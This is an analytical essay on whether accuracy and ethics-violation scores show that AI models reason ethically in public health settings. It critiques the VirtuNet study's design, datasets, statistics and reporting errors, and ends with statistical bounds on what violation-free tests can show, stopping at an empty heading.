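# Do High Accuracy and Low Violation Rates Show That an AI Model's Ethical Reasoning Generalises to Public Health?

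## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in health services do two kinds of work that raise ethical questions. Some monitor people. A camera on a hospital ward, for example, can detect a patient falling or a nurse touching a wound without gloves. Others give advice, as language models (the programs behind chatbots) do when someone asks about a vaccine, opioid use or violence at home. Developers usually test such a system on a dataset of recorded cases for which people have already written down the correct answers, and count how often the system's answers match. Some now also count how often the system breaks an ethical rule.

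The claim is that a model that was right most of the time and broke few rules on a handful of datasets can reason ethically in real public health settings where nobody has tested it. Qi and Zhao (2025), in *Ethical challenges in scene understanding for public health AI*, drew this conclusion about VirtuNet, a vision model they designed. After tests on two sets of health-related recordings, they wrote that the results support its "capacity to generalize ethical reasoning to real-world public health scenarios". Researchers draw a similar conclusion about language models. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, that many of his colleagues now credit these models with moral expertise, though he thinks nobody yet has a test for it.

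### The terms

Accuracy is the share of test items on which a model's output matches the label that the testers treat as correct. Suppose a hospital tests a fall-detection camera on 200 short clips, 40 of which show a patient falling. If the camera's model misses 8 falls and raises 8 false alarms, its output matches the label on 184 clips, so its accuracy is 92%.

A norm is a rule about which actions a situation permits, requires or forbids, such as "alert a nurse to every fall". The violation rate is the share of test items on which testers judge that the model broke a norm, but studies differ on what they count. The 8 missed falls are 4% of all the clips, but 20% of the clips in which this norm required an alert. A paper could report either figure as the violation rate.

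An output is ethically compliant if it breaks none of the listed norms, however it was produced. A camera system that sounds the alarm on all 200 clips fully complies with the norm about falls, but its accuracy is 20%, and nurses would probably soon stop using it.

Ethical reasoning is more demanding. It means identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and reaching a verdict because of them. A nurse who grabs a choking patient with bare hands violates the norm "gloves before contact". A person reasoning about the case would notice the emergency, weigh the small risk of infection against the delay of putting on gloves, and conclude that the nurse acted well. A model that excused the nurse because the clip was too dark to show her hands would reach the same verdict without any ethical reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly distinguishes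 moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The conclusion about real public health settings is a claim about competence, but a violation rate measures performance.

The two remaining terms describe where the test items come from. In an in-distribution test, they come from the same source as the training data. For example, engineers might train the fall detector on recordings from one ward and hold back 200 clips from those recordings for the test. In an out-of-distribution test, the items differ from the training data in a stated way, such as a new site, population or set of norms. Clips from a children's ward would qualify. Clips from the original ward would also qualify if the infection-control team had since rewritten the glove rule, because some of the right answers would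 have changed even though the images looked the same. Distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, can therefore lie in the norms as well as in the images.

### Bedside ethics and public health ethics

The ethics of medical care developed around the individual patient. Kass (2001), in *An Ethics Framework for Public Health*, traces it to disputes of the 1960s and 1970s over truth-telling, the right to refuse treatment and abuses in research on human subjects. The resulting codes gave priority to individual autonomy, mainly by requiring informed consent. That priority cannot be assumed in public health, which aims at the health of populations and often acts through governments. It uses measures such as quarantine and the reporting of diseases by name, which do not require each person's consent. The burden often falls on one group for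 the benefit of another. For example, people with a reportable disease give up some privacy mainly to protect people who do not have it.

The decision-makers also differ. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025), in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, contrast the one-to-one decisions of doctor and patient with the collective decisions of policymakers, community leaders and the general public.

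What public health ethics mostly asks, then, is when a burden on individuals is justified. Kass breaks this into six questions about a programme: its goals, how well it achieves them, its burdens, whether those could be lighter, whether its implementation is fair, and how to balance benefits against burdens. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, start from a loose set of moral considerations, among them preventing harm, fairness, liberty, privacy, honesty and trust. None of these is absolute. For cases in which protecting the public's health conflicts with the others, they propose five conditions:

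- effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health;
- proportionality: the probable benefits outweigh the moral considerations that the measure infringes;
- necessity: no less troubling strategy would reach the goal (paying people with tuberculosis to finish their treatment takes priority over detaining them, and anyone who favours detention carries the burden of proof);
- least infringement: the measure restricts liberty, intrudes on privacy and discloses information as little as the goal allows;
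- public justification: the agency explains the infringement to the people it affects, in terms they could in principle accept.

Ethicists disagree even about this list. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement are logically equivalent, so one of them is redundant. Some of the framework's authors thought the word "necessity" was too strong.

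Childress and colleagues also doubted that anyone could write an algorithm to resolve every conflict among these considerations, because their weights depend on the circumstances. For example, they judged that early calls for mandatory HIV screening of pregnant women met none of the five conditions. Then researchers established that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission from mother to fetus. Privacy and liberty mattered as much as before, but screening could now achieve more, so the balance shifted towards some type of screening programme, and the remaining argument was over whether it should be voluntary or compulsory. If Childress and colleagues are right, a list of norms written in advance cannot contain all the answers. A trained model might still be able to weigh such cases, because their doubt was about fixed procedures that always rank one value above another.

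### A camera on the ward

In *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare*, Luenprakansit and Schulman argue that ward cameras raise questions beyond bedside ethics. Sensors in shared hospital spaces capture patients, families, clinicians and other staff without giving them a chance to opt out, so consent between one doctor and one patient cannot settle the matter. They describe an early trial in which Dai and colleagues installed cameras in eight intensive care rooms. The hospital changed its privacy notice and informed the patients. The investigators masked faces and sensitive areas of the image, but acknowledged that they could not entirely eliminate masking errors.

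Suppose a camera of this kind monitors falls and glove use, and someone has to check the five conditions. Effectiveness depends on whether fewer patients come to harm after the cameras go up. If the ward sees two falls a year, proportionality is in doubt, because the cameras continuously film everyone in bed. Necessity requires comparing the camera with a pressure mat beside the bed or an extra nurse at night. A sensor that records only outlines, or a system that deletes its footage within the hour, might satisfy least infringement where ordinary video would not. Public justification requires that patients, visitors and cleaners hear the reasons. On fairness, Luenprakansit and Schulman also ask whether the hospital will use the output only for patient safety or for performance reviews as well, which staff would surely ask too.

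None of these questions can be answered from the clips. A test item can show whether someone was wearing gloves, but a model could judge every such item correctly on a ward where the camera should never have been installed.

The hospital can answer the larger questions itself and leave the model the narrow task of spotting falls and bare hands. Many institutions would rightly prefer this. But then people do the ethical reasoning, and good test scores are evidence only of how well the model recognises what it is shown.

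### Five steps from scores to the ward

To get from two percentages to ethical reasoning in real public health settings, five things must be true.

| What must be true | How it could fail for the ward camera | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | The labellers marked every ungloved contact as wrong, emergencies included | Agreement among independent labellers; a record of who they were and what rules they applied |
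| The scores measure ethical reasoning and not something easier | The model responds to the colour of gloves | Experiments that change one feature of an item at a time |
| The sample is large enough | The test contains three emergencies | Statistical bounds on the error rate |
| The result carries over to new settings | The next hospital has darker rooms and a different glove rule | Tests on data from new places, populations and norms |
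| Good output leads to good outcomes once people use it | Nurses stop responding to the alarm | Studies with users and in live services |

The claim depends on all five steps, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 90% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real values for most published models.

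Labels are least troublesome when the question is factual. Three people watching a clip will mostly agree on whether someone fell, but they are less likely to agree on whether a burden is justified. Kass considers disagreement over the details almost certain, and her remedy is a fair procedure, with public hearings for heavily burdensome programmes and due weight for minority views. Datasets tend to use a simpler procedure. Qi and Zhao, for instance, had three experts label clips as ethically admissible or not and took the majority vote. High agreement among three experts is evidence that they applied a standard consistently, but they may still share a blind spot, which is quite likely if they come from the same profession. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a related worry that existing evaluations of language models mainly check whether a model matches human judgements.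 *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing structural conditions instead of using a human answer key. That would avoid the dispute over whose labels to use, but it would leave open whether the model's values are good.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Memory is an obvious rival explanation for language models' ethics scores. May points out that the models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts wrote and the commentary on the answers. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) criticise most tests for using prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. When they embedded the relevant features among irrelevant details, as in real cases, several language models did significantly worse than humans at identifying them.

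Scores can also understate a model's ability. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68% to 72% of the rubric content when they answered freely, and 84% to 89% when they were asked to write a rubric themselves, as the philosophers had done. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests had underestimated the models. Their results call for some caution, because four much smaller models covered only 54% to 58% in free answers but 81% to 86% when writing rubrics, nearly level with the leaders. A task on which weak and strong models nearly tie may be measuring how many considerations a model can list. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from being able to organise them into a reasonable answer,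 and a health agency would need the second ability in a hard case.

Even if a model's output is good, its reasoning matters because no test can include every case that a public health system will meet. A model that reaches its verdicts for the right reasons has some chance of handling a case that nobody foresaw. May and his co-authors, several of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. For a narrow task in a stable setting, the reasoning may not matter.

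Sample size is the easiest of the five to deal with, since anyone can calculate how strong a conclusion a given number of test items supports. However, the relevant count is often smaller than the total number of items. For example, a thousand clips from one ward are evidence about only that ward.

Generalising to new settings is a separate problem, which more data from the old setting cannot solve. Developers often use recordings of people acting out events, and an actor's fall may look little like a frail patient's fall at night. External validation checks for this problem by testing a finished model on data from places or times that were not used to build it. Norms are harder to transfer than images. Qi and Zhao concede that their system's dependence on predefined norms may hinder its adaptation to unfamiliar or culturally varied ones, which bears directly on the claim about real-world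 scenarios. For language models, *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Wornow and colleagues, which found that unrepresentative datasets limited how far most clinical models generalise.

The last step in the argument is from the model's output to people's health. A silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but its output is hidden from staff and affects no one, can measure how often the model is right under real conditions, but not what nurses do when it raises an alarm. Zhou and colleagues held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten people who had sought health information online, and grouped the risks participants described into four categories: individuals, human-centred care, the information ecosystem and accountability for the technology. A reader checking one chatbot answer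 at a time could easily miss most of the risks in the last three categories.

Kass made the general point in 2001, about programmes that did not involve AI. A health education programme may pass a narrow evaluation because participants understood the message, yet still fail because nobody changed their behaviour and rates of illness and death did not change. As a rule of thumb, she requires stronger evidence that a programme will achieve its goal when it costs more, restricts liberty more or places more of a burden on groups that are already vulnerable. By that rule, a camera that films everyone on a ward needs stronger evidence than a poster about hand-washing.

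## A published example: the VirtuNet study

Qi and Zhao's VirtuNet study, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2025, is a useful example because it gives the model's formulas and reports both accuracy and violation rates for seven models. Readers can use these to work out what a violation would have to be in such a system and how much information the violation rate adds to the accuracy.

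### How the model works

VirtuNet takes in a scene, such as a short video clip, and assigns a probability to each action on a fixed list. Between input and output, it has a norm-encoding layer, a "deontic" attention layer (deontic means relating to duties and prohibitions) and an ethical projection layer.

Norm encoding comes first. The network converts the scene $s$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, that describe its features. Each norm $i$ has its own list of numbers, $e_i$, of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function $\sigma$:

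$$\kappa_i(s)=\sigma(\phi(s)\cdot e_i)$$

A high score $\kappa_i$ should mean that the scene is compatible with norm $i$.

The attention layer gives each feature a weight and multiplies the feature by it, so that features relevant to the norms, such as bare hands, can count for more. The weights add up to 1:

$$a_j(s)=\frac{\exp(\phi(s)\cdot w_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\phi(s)\cdot w_k)}$$

Qi and Zhao write that these weights derive from the compatibility scores, but in the printed formula the weights depend only on the scene's features and on numbers $w_j$ that the network learns in training. The scores $\kappa_i$ do not appear in any later equation either. They could still matter if training penalised the network for bad scores, but the paper gives no such penalty.

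The projection layer accounts for stakeholders, such as patients and hospital managers. Each stakeholder has a number for how much they favour an action and a weight for how much their view counts. The model multiplies its representation of the action by the weighted average of these numbers. Averaging hides conflict between stakeholders. If patients rate an action at +1, managers rate it at −1 and both have equal weight, the average is 0, the same as for an action that nobody cares about. This is a serious problem for public health, because hard cases often involve one group bearing a burden for another's benefit.

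The network then computes a raw score $\ell_j$ for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual way to do this is a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. VirtuNet uses a masked softmax:

$$\hat\pi(a_j\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\ell_j(s))\cdot m_j(s)}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k(s))\cdot m_k(s)}$$

Here $m_j(s)$ is 1 if action $j$ complies with every norm in scene $s$, and 0 if it breaks any of them.

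For example, suppose a patient falls and the possible actions are to alert a nurse, to do nothing and to make a note in the log. The network's raw scores for these are 1, 3 and 0. An ordinary softmax would turn them into probabilities of 11% for the alert, 84% for doing nothing and 4% for the note. If a norm forbids doing nothing after a fall, the mask sets that probability to zero and the other two scale up, to 73% for the alert and 27% for the note.

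### Why a correct mask would leave no violations

If the mask is right about the scene and about the norms, every forbidden action has a probability of exactly zero. The violation rate is then 0%, however poor the raw scores are. Qi and Zhao report violation rates of 9.8% and 11.2% on their two health datasets. If the tested model followed the printed formula, there are three possible sources for these violations:

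- The model misread the scene. If it misses the fall in the example, the norm about falls does not apply, so the mask leaves all three actions open and the model does nothing with a probability of 84%.
- The norms in the model differed from the norms that the annotators applied. For instance, the annotators may have counted a late alarm as a violation while the model's list only required an alarm.
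- No action complied with every norm. If one norm forbids touching a patient without gloves and another forbids delaying help, both options with a choking patient break a rule. The formula then divides zero by zero. For such scenes the paper has a fallback that picks the action with the smallest total weight of broken norms, so at least one violation is unavoidable.

Violations caused by misreading a scene or by a mismatch of norms are errors of perception and specification, respectively. Only scenes without a permissible action involve a moral conflict, and the paper does not report how many clips showed such scenes. Its examples, such as ignoring signs of an emergency or touching a patient without gloves, suggest that most clips involved a single norm. If so, most violations were probably errors of perception or specification.

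The clips without a violation are no better as evidence of reasoning. Whoever wrote the norms decided which actions are forbidden, and the mask only blocks those actions. A perfect mask would guarantee ethical compliance, as the term has been used so far, even for a network that chose among the permitted actions at random.

The paper also does not make clear what an "action" is in the health tests. The formulas describe an agent that chooses what to do, but the clips show other people acting, and the models that Qi and Zhao compare with VirtuNet are networks for recognising what those people do. If an action is the model's response, such as raising an alarm, the paper should list the possible responses, and it does not. If an action is the label that the model gives to a clip, the mask would prevent a ward camera from outputting "ungloved contact", because ungloved contact is forbidden, even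 though the camera is there to detect it.

### The procedure for hard cases

Qi and Zhao accept that the layers alone cannot resolve dilemmas, so they add what they call the reflective equilibrium strategy. In philosophy, reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit. In VirtuNet, each norm has a priority weight, and people label actions Good or Bad. The rule printed in the paper lowers a norm's weight when people label an action Good although it broke the norm, and raises the weight when they label an action Bad although it complied.

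Lowering the weight makes sense. If people approve of a nurse who grabs a choking patient with bare hands, the glove norm should count for less. Raising it seems backwards. If the nurse lets the patient choke while she puts on gloves, and people label this Bad, the glove norm's weight goes up because she complied with it, and the next compromise favours gloves even more. This may only be a misprint, but anyone who built the system from the paper would reproduce the error.

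Another formula is meant to choose among actions that are permissible but contentious. It subtracts a penalty for broken norms from the stakeholders' weighted preferences. But the paper defines a permissible action as one that breaks no norms, so the penalty is always zero and the formula selects the action with the highest average preference.

The procedure ends when the norm weights and action probabilities barely change between updates. This stability is not evidence that the norms are good, because the weights can stabilise just as well when everyone who gives feedback shares a prejudice.

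This procedure is the part of the design closest to ethical reasoning, because it relates norms to judgements about cases. The paper reports no experiment that compares VirtuNet with and without the procedure, and none that shows the norm weights changing in response to feedback. Even if every formula were correct, the results would not show whether the procedure works.

### Most of the tests concern traffic

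The main comparisons use four driving datasets: Carla (simulated streets), Waymo Open and ApolloScape (recordings of real roads), and NGSIM (vehicle tracking on highways and main roads). VirtuNet's accuracy on them ranges from 87.14% to 91.73%, which is 2.7 to 3.4 percentage points higher than the best of six existing networks. Qi and Zhao give no violation rates for these datasets and do not list the norms the model applied to traffic.

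All of the paper's ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a model at a time, use the same datasets. Removing any one of the three layers lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 5.9 points. Qi and Zhao say the drop after removing the norm-encoding layer shows "the essential role of ethical norm representations". But these scores measure how well the model classifies traffic scenes, and a layer can improve them by giving the network more adjustable numbers, whatever those numbers represent. One could check this by replacing the numbers that encode the norms with random ones, freezing them and retraining the model. If accuracy stayed the same, it would not have depended on the content of the norms.

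The large drops in accuracy make this check more pressing. In 11 of the 12 ablations, the reduced model was less accurate than the best existing network, so nearly all of VirtuNet's lead depends on having all three ethics layers. It is hard to see why norms would matter so much for classifying traffic. If the printed formulas are complete, removing the norm scores should have changed nothing.

### NTU RGB+D: volunteers acting for cameras

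To connect driving to public health, Qi and Zhao ran what they call supplementary evaluations on two more datasets. The first, *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016), is a well-known collection of staged actions. Forty people aged 10 to 35 performed the actions in front of Microsoft Kinect cameras, which record depth and the positions of 25 body joints as well as ordinary video. Of the 60 kinds of action, 40 are everyday ones such as drinking and reading, 11 involve two people, such as hugging or punching, and 9 relate to health, including sneezing, staggering and falling down.

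Three cameras filmed every performance at once, from the front and from 45 degrees to either side. Each person performed each action twice, once facing the left camera and once facing the right. The researchers also varied the cameras' height between 0.5 and 2.7 metres and their distance between 2 and 4.5 metres. This produced 56,880 clips.

Shahroudy and colleagues defined two standard ways to split the clips into training and test sets. In the cross-subject split, 20 people supply the 40,320 training clips and the other 20 supply the 16,560 test clips. In the cross-view split, two cameras supply the 37,920 training clips and the third supplies the 18,960 test clips. The cross-view split is easier in one respect, because the three cameras filmed the same performances, so a person's fall shown in a test clip also appears in the training clips from another angle. Qi and Zhao do not state which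 split they used, if either. Both would be in-distribution tests in the sense used here, because the training and test clips come from the same recording project, although the cross-subject split does test the model on new people.

The norms fit the clips badly because the clips are so short. Qi and Zhao based the norms on falls, prolonged inactivity and physical distress, and counted "unresponsive behavior following a fall" and disregard of emergency cues as violations. The dataset has about 4 million frames in 56,880 clips, or roughly 70 frames per clip on average, which is a little over two seconds at 30 frames per second. That is long enough to show a volunteer falling over, but not prolonged inactivity, and hardly long enough to show that nobody came to help. The researchers could have joined clips together or selected unusually long ones, but they do not mention doing so. If they did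 neither, the annotators must have inferred the violation from the type of action.

The volunteers also differ from the people fall detectors are mainly meant for. Nobody in the dataset was older than 35, and all the falls were staged. Finding out how much this matters requires training models on staged falls and testing them on real ones.

Researchers who wanted this kind of data had few alternatives, though. *NTU RGB+D 120* (Liu, Shahroudy and colleagues, 2019), which extended the collection, noted that there was no public source of natural 3D video comparable to YouTube for ordinary video. The extended version has 120 kinds of action, 106 people aged 10 to 57 and 96 different backgrounds. One recognition method scored 79.6% and 84.8% on the two standard splits of the original, but only 58.4% and 57.9% on the two splits of the extended version. The actions, people and backgrounds all changed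 together, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes, but it does show how strongly an accuracy figure depends on what is in the dataset.

The VirtuNet test may also have been easier than the standard one. In Qi and Zhao's table, the weakest of six existing networks scores 83.84% on NTU RGB+D, while another method, listed by Liu and colleagues, scored only 69.2% and 77.7% on the original dataset's standard splits. Better training may account for some of the difference, but the VirtuNet test may have used fewer kinds of action. Readers cannot tell without a list of the actions.

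### The intensive care dataset that cannot be traced

The second health dataset, RICO, matters more for the claim because Qi and Zhao describe it as showing real interactions in an intensive care unit. Its violations include touching a patient without gloves, lacking protective equipment and making unauthorised contact with a patient.

However, the paper gives no reference for RICO. It does not name the hospital or the people who made the recordings, or give the number of patients and clips, apart from a subset of 400 that experts labelled. A web search for an intensive care dataset of that name found nothing. The paper's data availability statement says only that the original contributions are in the article and its supplement. The paper also has no statement about ethical approval or patients' consent, which is surprising given that it is about the ethics of filming patients.

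The dataset may still exist, and hospitals have good reasons to keep such recordings private. But even a private dataset can be described, as some hospital recordings have been. The *Hand Washing Video Dataset*, for example, names Jurmala Hospital in Latvia as its source and contains 2,427 episodes of medical staff washing their hands at work, almost all of them annotated by two people. Lee, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Videos in an Intensive Care Unit*, identify their ward at Box Hill Hospital in Melbourne and give the dataset a permanent identifier. For RICO, nobody outside the project can check whether the recordings are real, how many staff appear in them, or whether the same nurses appear in both the training and the test clips.

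### The results on the health datasets

Qi and Zhao compared VirtuNet with six existing action-recognition networks and averaged the results over three training runs. They define the violation rate as the proportion of ethically inadmissible actions. For the intensive care clips, they call it the hygiene violation rate.

| Model | NTU RGB+D: accuracy | NTU RGB+D: violations | RICO: accuracy | RICO: violations |
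|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 83.84% | 23.0% | 80.14% | 25.4% |
| P-LSTM | 84.76% | 21.4% | 78.32% | 28.1% |
| I3D | 85.94% | 17.2% | 82.90% | 23.6% |
| GRU-Attention | 86.45% | 18.7% | 80.10% | 26.3% |
| SlowFast | 87.31% | 14.9% | 85.21% | 20.1% |
| ST-GCN | 88.10% | 15.3% | 82.75% | 22.4% |
| VirtuNet | 90.55% | 9.8% | 87.88% | 11.2% |

VirtuNet ranks first in every column. The paper also gives each model a score for "ethical compliance" on NTU RGB+D and "ethical projection" on RICO. These scores add little evidence beyond the violation rate, because for all seven models on both datasets they are within 0.02 of 1 minus that rate. For example, VirtuNet's compliance score of 0.902 is exactly 1 minus its violation rate of 0.098.

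According to the abstract, VirtuNet commits fewer violations than "traditional constraint-based systems". None of the six networks in the table is such a system, and the paper does not mention giving any of them the norms. A natural test would have been to attach VirtuNet's mask to SlowFast, the existing network with the fewest violations. If SlowFast's rate on RICO had then dropped from 20.1% to about 11%, the improvement would have come from the list of rules rather than from anything VirtuNet had learned.

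### Does the violation rate add anything to the accuracy?

If violations come mostly from misread scenes, the violation rate should rise and fall with the ordinary error rate. The calculations in this part use the table's figures to check this roughly, and do not come from the paper.

Across the seven models, the correlation between accuracy and violation rate is about −0.98 on NTU RGB+D and −0.96 on RICO. A correlation of −1 would mean all seven points lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. So ranking the models by violation rate gives mostly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

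A stricter check is to fit a straight line to the six existing networks alone and use it to predict the violation rate of a model as accurate as VirtuNet. For NTU RGB+D, the predicted rate is 9.6%, and VirtuNet's actual rate was 9.8%. By this measure, the ethics layers achieved nothing on that dataset beyond better recognition.

For RICO, by contrast, VirtuNet scored 11.2%, 6 percentage points lower than the 17.2% the line predicts. This is the best evidence in the paper that the design reduces violations by more than VirtuNet's accuracy explains. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a new model with the same accuracy should score between about 15% and 20%, so 11.2% would be surprising.

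Six points cannot carry much weight, though. VirtuNet is 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best of the six networks on RICO, so the prediction extends the line into a region where there are no data. The six results are also not independent, because all the networks faced the same clips. And the choice of a straight line matters. On NTU RGB+D the fitted line reaches zero violations at an accuracy of about 95.5% and goes negative after that, which is impossible. One could instead assume that violations are proportional to errors, so that a model without errors has no violations. This changes both predictions:

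| | NTU RGB+D | RICO |
|---|---|---|
| VirtuNet's reported violation rate | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Prediction from a straight line | 9.6% | 17.2% |
| Prediction if violations are proportional to errors | 12.6% | 16.0% |

Under the proportional assumption, VirtuNet does better than expected on both datasets, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. Its advantage on RICO therefore holds under both methods, but whether it has an advantage on NTU RGB+D depends on the method used.

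If the advantage on RICO is real, the simplest explanation is that VirtuNet had the list of hygiene rules and the other networks did not. Qi and Zhao chose the norms that went into the model and also defined the violations, so a close match between the two would favour their model. This would still be an engineering result, and a hospital with a fixed glove rule might find it useful. But following a supplied rule more often than models that never received it does not show that a model can reason about cases the rule does not cover. A hospital with a different rule would need to supply a different list, and Qi and Zhao did not test VirtuNet with one.

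### The experts' labels

Qi and Zhao also compared the models' outputs with the three experts' majority labels (admissible or not) for 800 clips, 400 from each dataset. VirtuNet agreed with these labels on 92.3% of the NTU RGB+D clips and 89.6% of the RICO clips. I3D came next, with 85.6% and 81.4%. However, this comparison includes only three of the six networks and leaves out SlowFast.

How impressive 92.3% is depends on how often one could match the experts by giving the same answer every time. If 95% of the clips were admissible, a program that called everything admissible would score 95%. The paper does not give the share, but it can be estimated from two other figures: the experts agreed on 91.2% of clips, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement between two people and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect from chance, then

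$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement between two people, so with three experts it is usually averaged over the three possible pairs. The 91.2% cannot be an average over pairs, because with only two labels and agreement this high, chance agreement is at least about 50%, which would limit kappa to about 0.83.

The figures are consistent if 91.2% is the share of clips on which all three experts agreed. On the other 8.8% they split two to one, so one of the three pairs still agreed. The average agreement between pairs is then 91.2% + 8.8%/3, or 94.1%. With a kappa of 0.84, this implies a chance agreement of 63%. Chance agreement is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of labels in the larger class, so $p$ is about 76%.

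On this reading, a program that gave every clip the more common label would agree with the experts about 76% of the time. The weakest network in the comparison, GRU-Attention, scored barely better, at 81.2% and 78.5% on the two datasets. VirtuNet beat this program by about 16 and 14 points, assuming that both datasets had the same mix of labels. That is a real improvement, but smaller than "92.3% agreement" suggests. A typical expert matched the majority on about 97% of clips, so VirtuNet disagreed with the majority far more often than the experts did.

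VirtuNet's answer differed from the experts' majority answer on roughly 73 of the 800 clips, and the experts were split on about 70. The paper does not break the errors down, so the overlap between these two groups is unknown. If they were largely the same clips, the model mostly failed where the experts also disagreed. If they were different clips, it failed where all three experts agreed, which would be more worrying in a hospital.

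The wording of the measure also makes it unclear what counts as an action. The experts labelled actions they observed in the clips, but the agreement formula divides by the number of "model-selected actions".

Another measure, "stakeholder consistency", compares the weights the model gives stakeholders with those experts would give. VirtuNet scored 0.881 and 0.857, where 1 is a perfect match. Qi and Zhao do not explain how they obtained the experts' weights, and the measure is lenient. Suppose experts give four stakeholders weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A program that always weights stakeholders equally would give each 0.25. It would be off by 0.1 on average, so it would score 0.90.

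### Errors in the paper and its stated limits

Some of the paper's problems are reporting errors. Its references for the four driving datasets lead to unrelated work: a review of AI in higher education, a survey of language models in healthcare, an article on governing medical AI, and one on the ethics of using AI in research. The references for the six networks in the driving tests are also wrong. For example, the one for Mask R-CNN leads to a dataset of indoor scenes.

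In the introduction, Qi and Zhao claim a 12% to 18% gain in accuracy on three real-world datasets. Their tables show gains of 2.45 to 3.42 percentage points over the best existing network on each of the six datasets. Even the largest gain over the weakest network, on RICO, is 9.6 points. The introduction also lists a method for reducing demographic bias as one of the paper's contributions, but the paper describes no such method and gives no results by age, sex or ethnicity.

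A mistake in the discussion of the ablations affects its conclusion. Qi and Zhao write that removing the projection layer, which enforces the norms, did the most harm on ApolloScape and NGSIM. They cite a drop in the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) to 81.89% on ApolloScape. In their table, that figure is for the model without the norm-encoding layer, and removing that layer did more harm than removing the projection layer on both datasets. They also credit the results to "the strengths outlined in the method.txt file", which is not part of the article.

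The reported spread between training runs is also odd. Every accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03, across all models and datasets. If these are percentage points, 0.02 is about three clips in the cross-subject test set of NTU RGB+D. Networks that start from different random numbers would normally vary more than that, and less uniformly.

Such errors lower the confidence one should have in figures that nobody else can reproduce, such as the RICO figures, but they do not show that the main results are false. According to the publisher's page for Qi and Zhao, the journal received the paper on 28 October 2025 and accepted it six days later, although these dates alone do not show how careful the review was. Web searches found no correction or retraction.

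Qi and Zhao are more cautious in their closing pages than in their results. Besides the dependence on predefined norms, they name the quality of feedback as a limit, since the people who label actions Good or Bad in a real service may be few, inconsistent or biased. They call for data from more parts of the world, and suggest that ethics panels, public health authorities and affected communities should help choose the norms. They also say their experiments took place in "simulated public health scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier conclusion about real-world scenarios.

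## What statistics and learning theory allow

A more careful study could avoid most of the VirtuNet paper's problems. Suppose a hospital has a well-documented dataset and labels that nobody disputes, and its model breaks no norm in the test. Statistics and learning theory still limit what the hospital can conclude about other cases, wards and rules. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how much these limits matter.

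### What a test without violations can rule out

Let $p$ be the model's true violation rate in the long run. The chance that it gets through one case without a violation is $1-p$, and the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, a test without violations rules out any $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate that survives is therefore the solution of

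$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p\approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the hospital's test has 400 clips (an invented number), the upper bound is 3/400, or 0.75%. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of one violation in 133 cases.

The number $n$ should include only cases in which the model could have broken the norm. If just three of the 400 clips show an emergency, then $n$ is 3 for norms about emergencies. The shortcut $3/n$ fails for such small numbers, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 63% on the violation rate. A model that mishandled 60% of emergencies would still get all three right about 6% of the time.

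The derivation also assumes that the cases are independent, and clips of the same person are not. A model that correctly judges one clip of a nurse will probably judge the next one correctly too, because her hands, her uniform and the lighting are the same. The standard correction shrinks $n$ to an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of clips per person, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike the results are for two clips of the same person than for clips of different people. At $\rho=0$ they are no more alike, and at $\rho=1$ every clip of a person gives the same result. Suppose the 400 clips show 20 people, with 20 clips each, and $\rho$ is 0.1 (these numbers are all invented). The denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 clips give about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the upper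 bound on the violation rate rises from 0.75% to about 2.2%.

Filming the same people for longer helps little. With 2,000 clips of these 20 people, the effective number of clips would be about 183, and no amount of footage could raise it above 200.

The correction applies to wards as well as people. Suppose all 400 clips come from one ward, and results from the same ward have a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ (also invented). As evidence about wards in general, the clips count as about 19 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of about 15%. A claim about public health settings in general needs this second correction, although a hospital that will only use the model on that ward can ignore it. The general claim also needs an estimate of $\rho$ from elsewhere, because data from one ward contain no information about how much wards differ.

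### Rare events and large numbers of decisions

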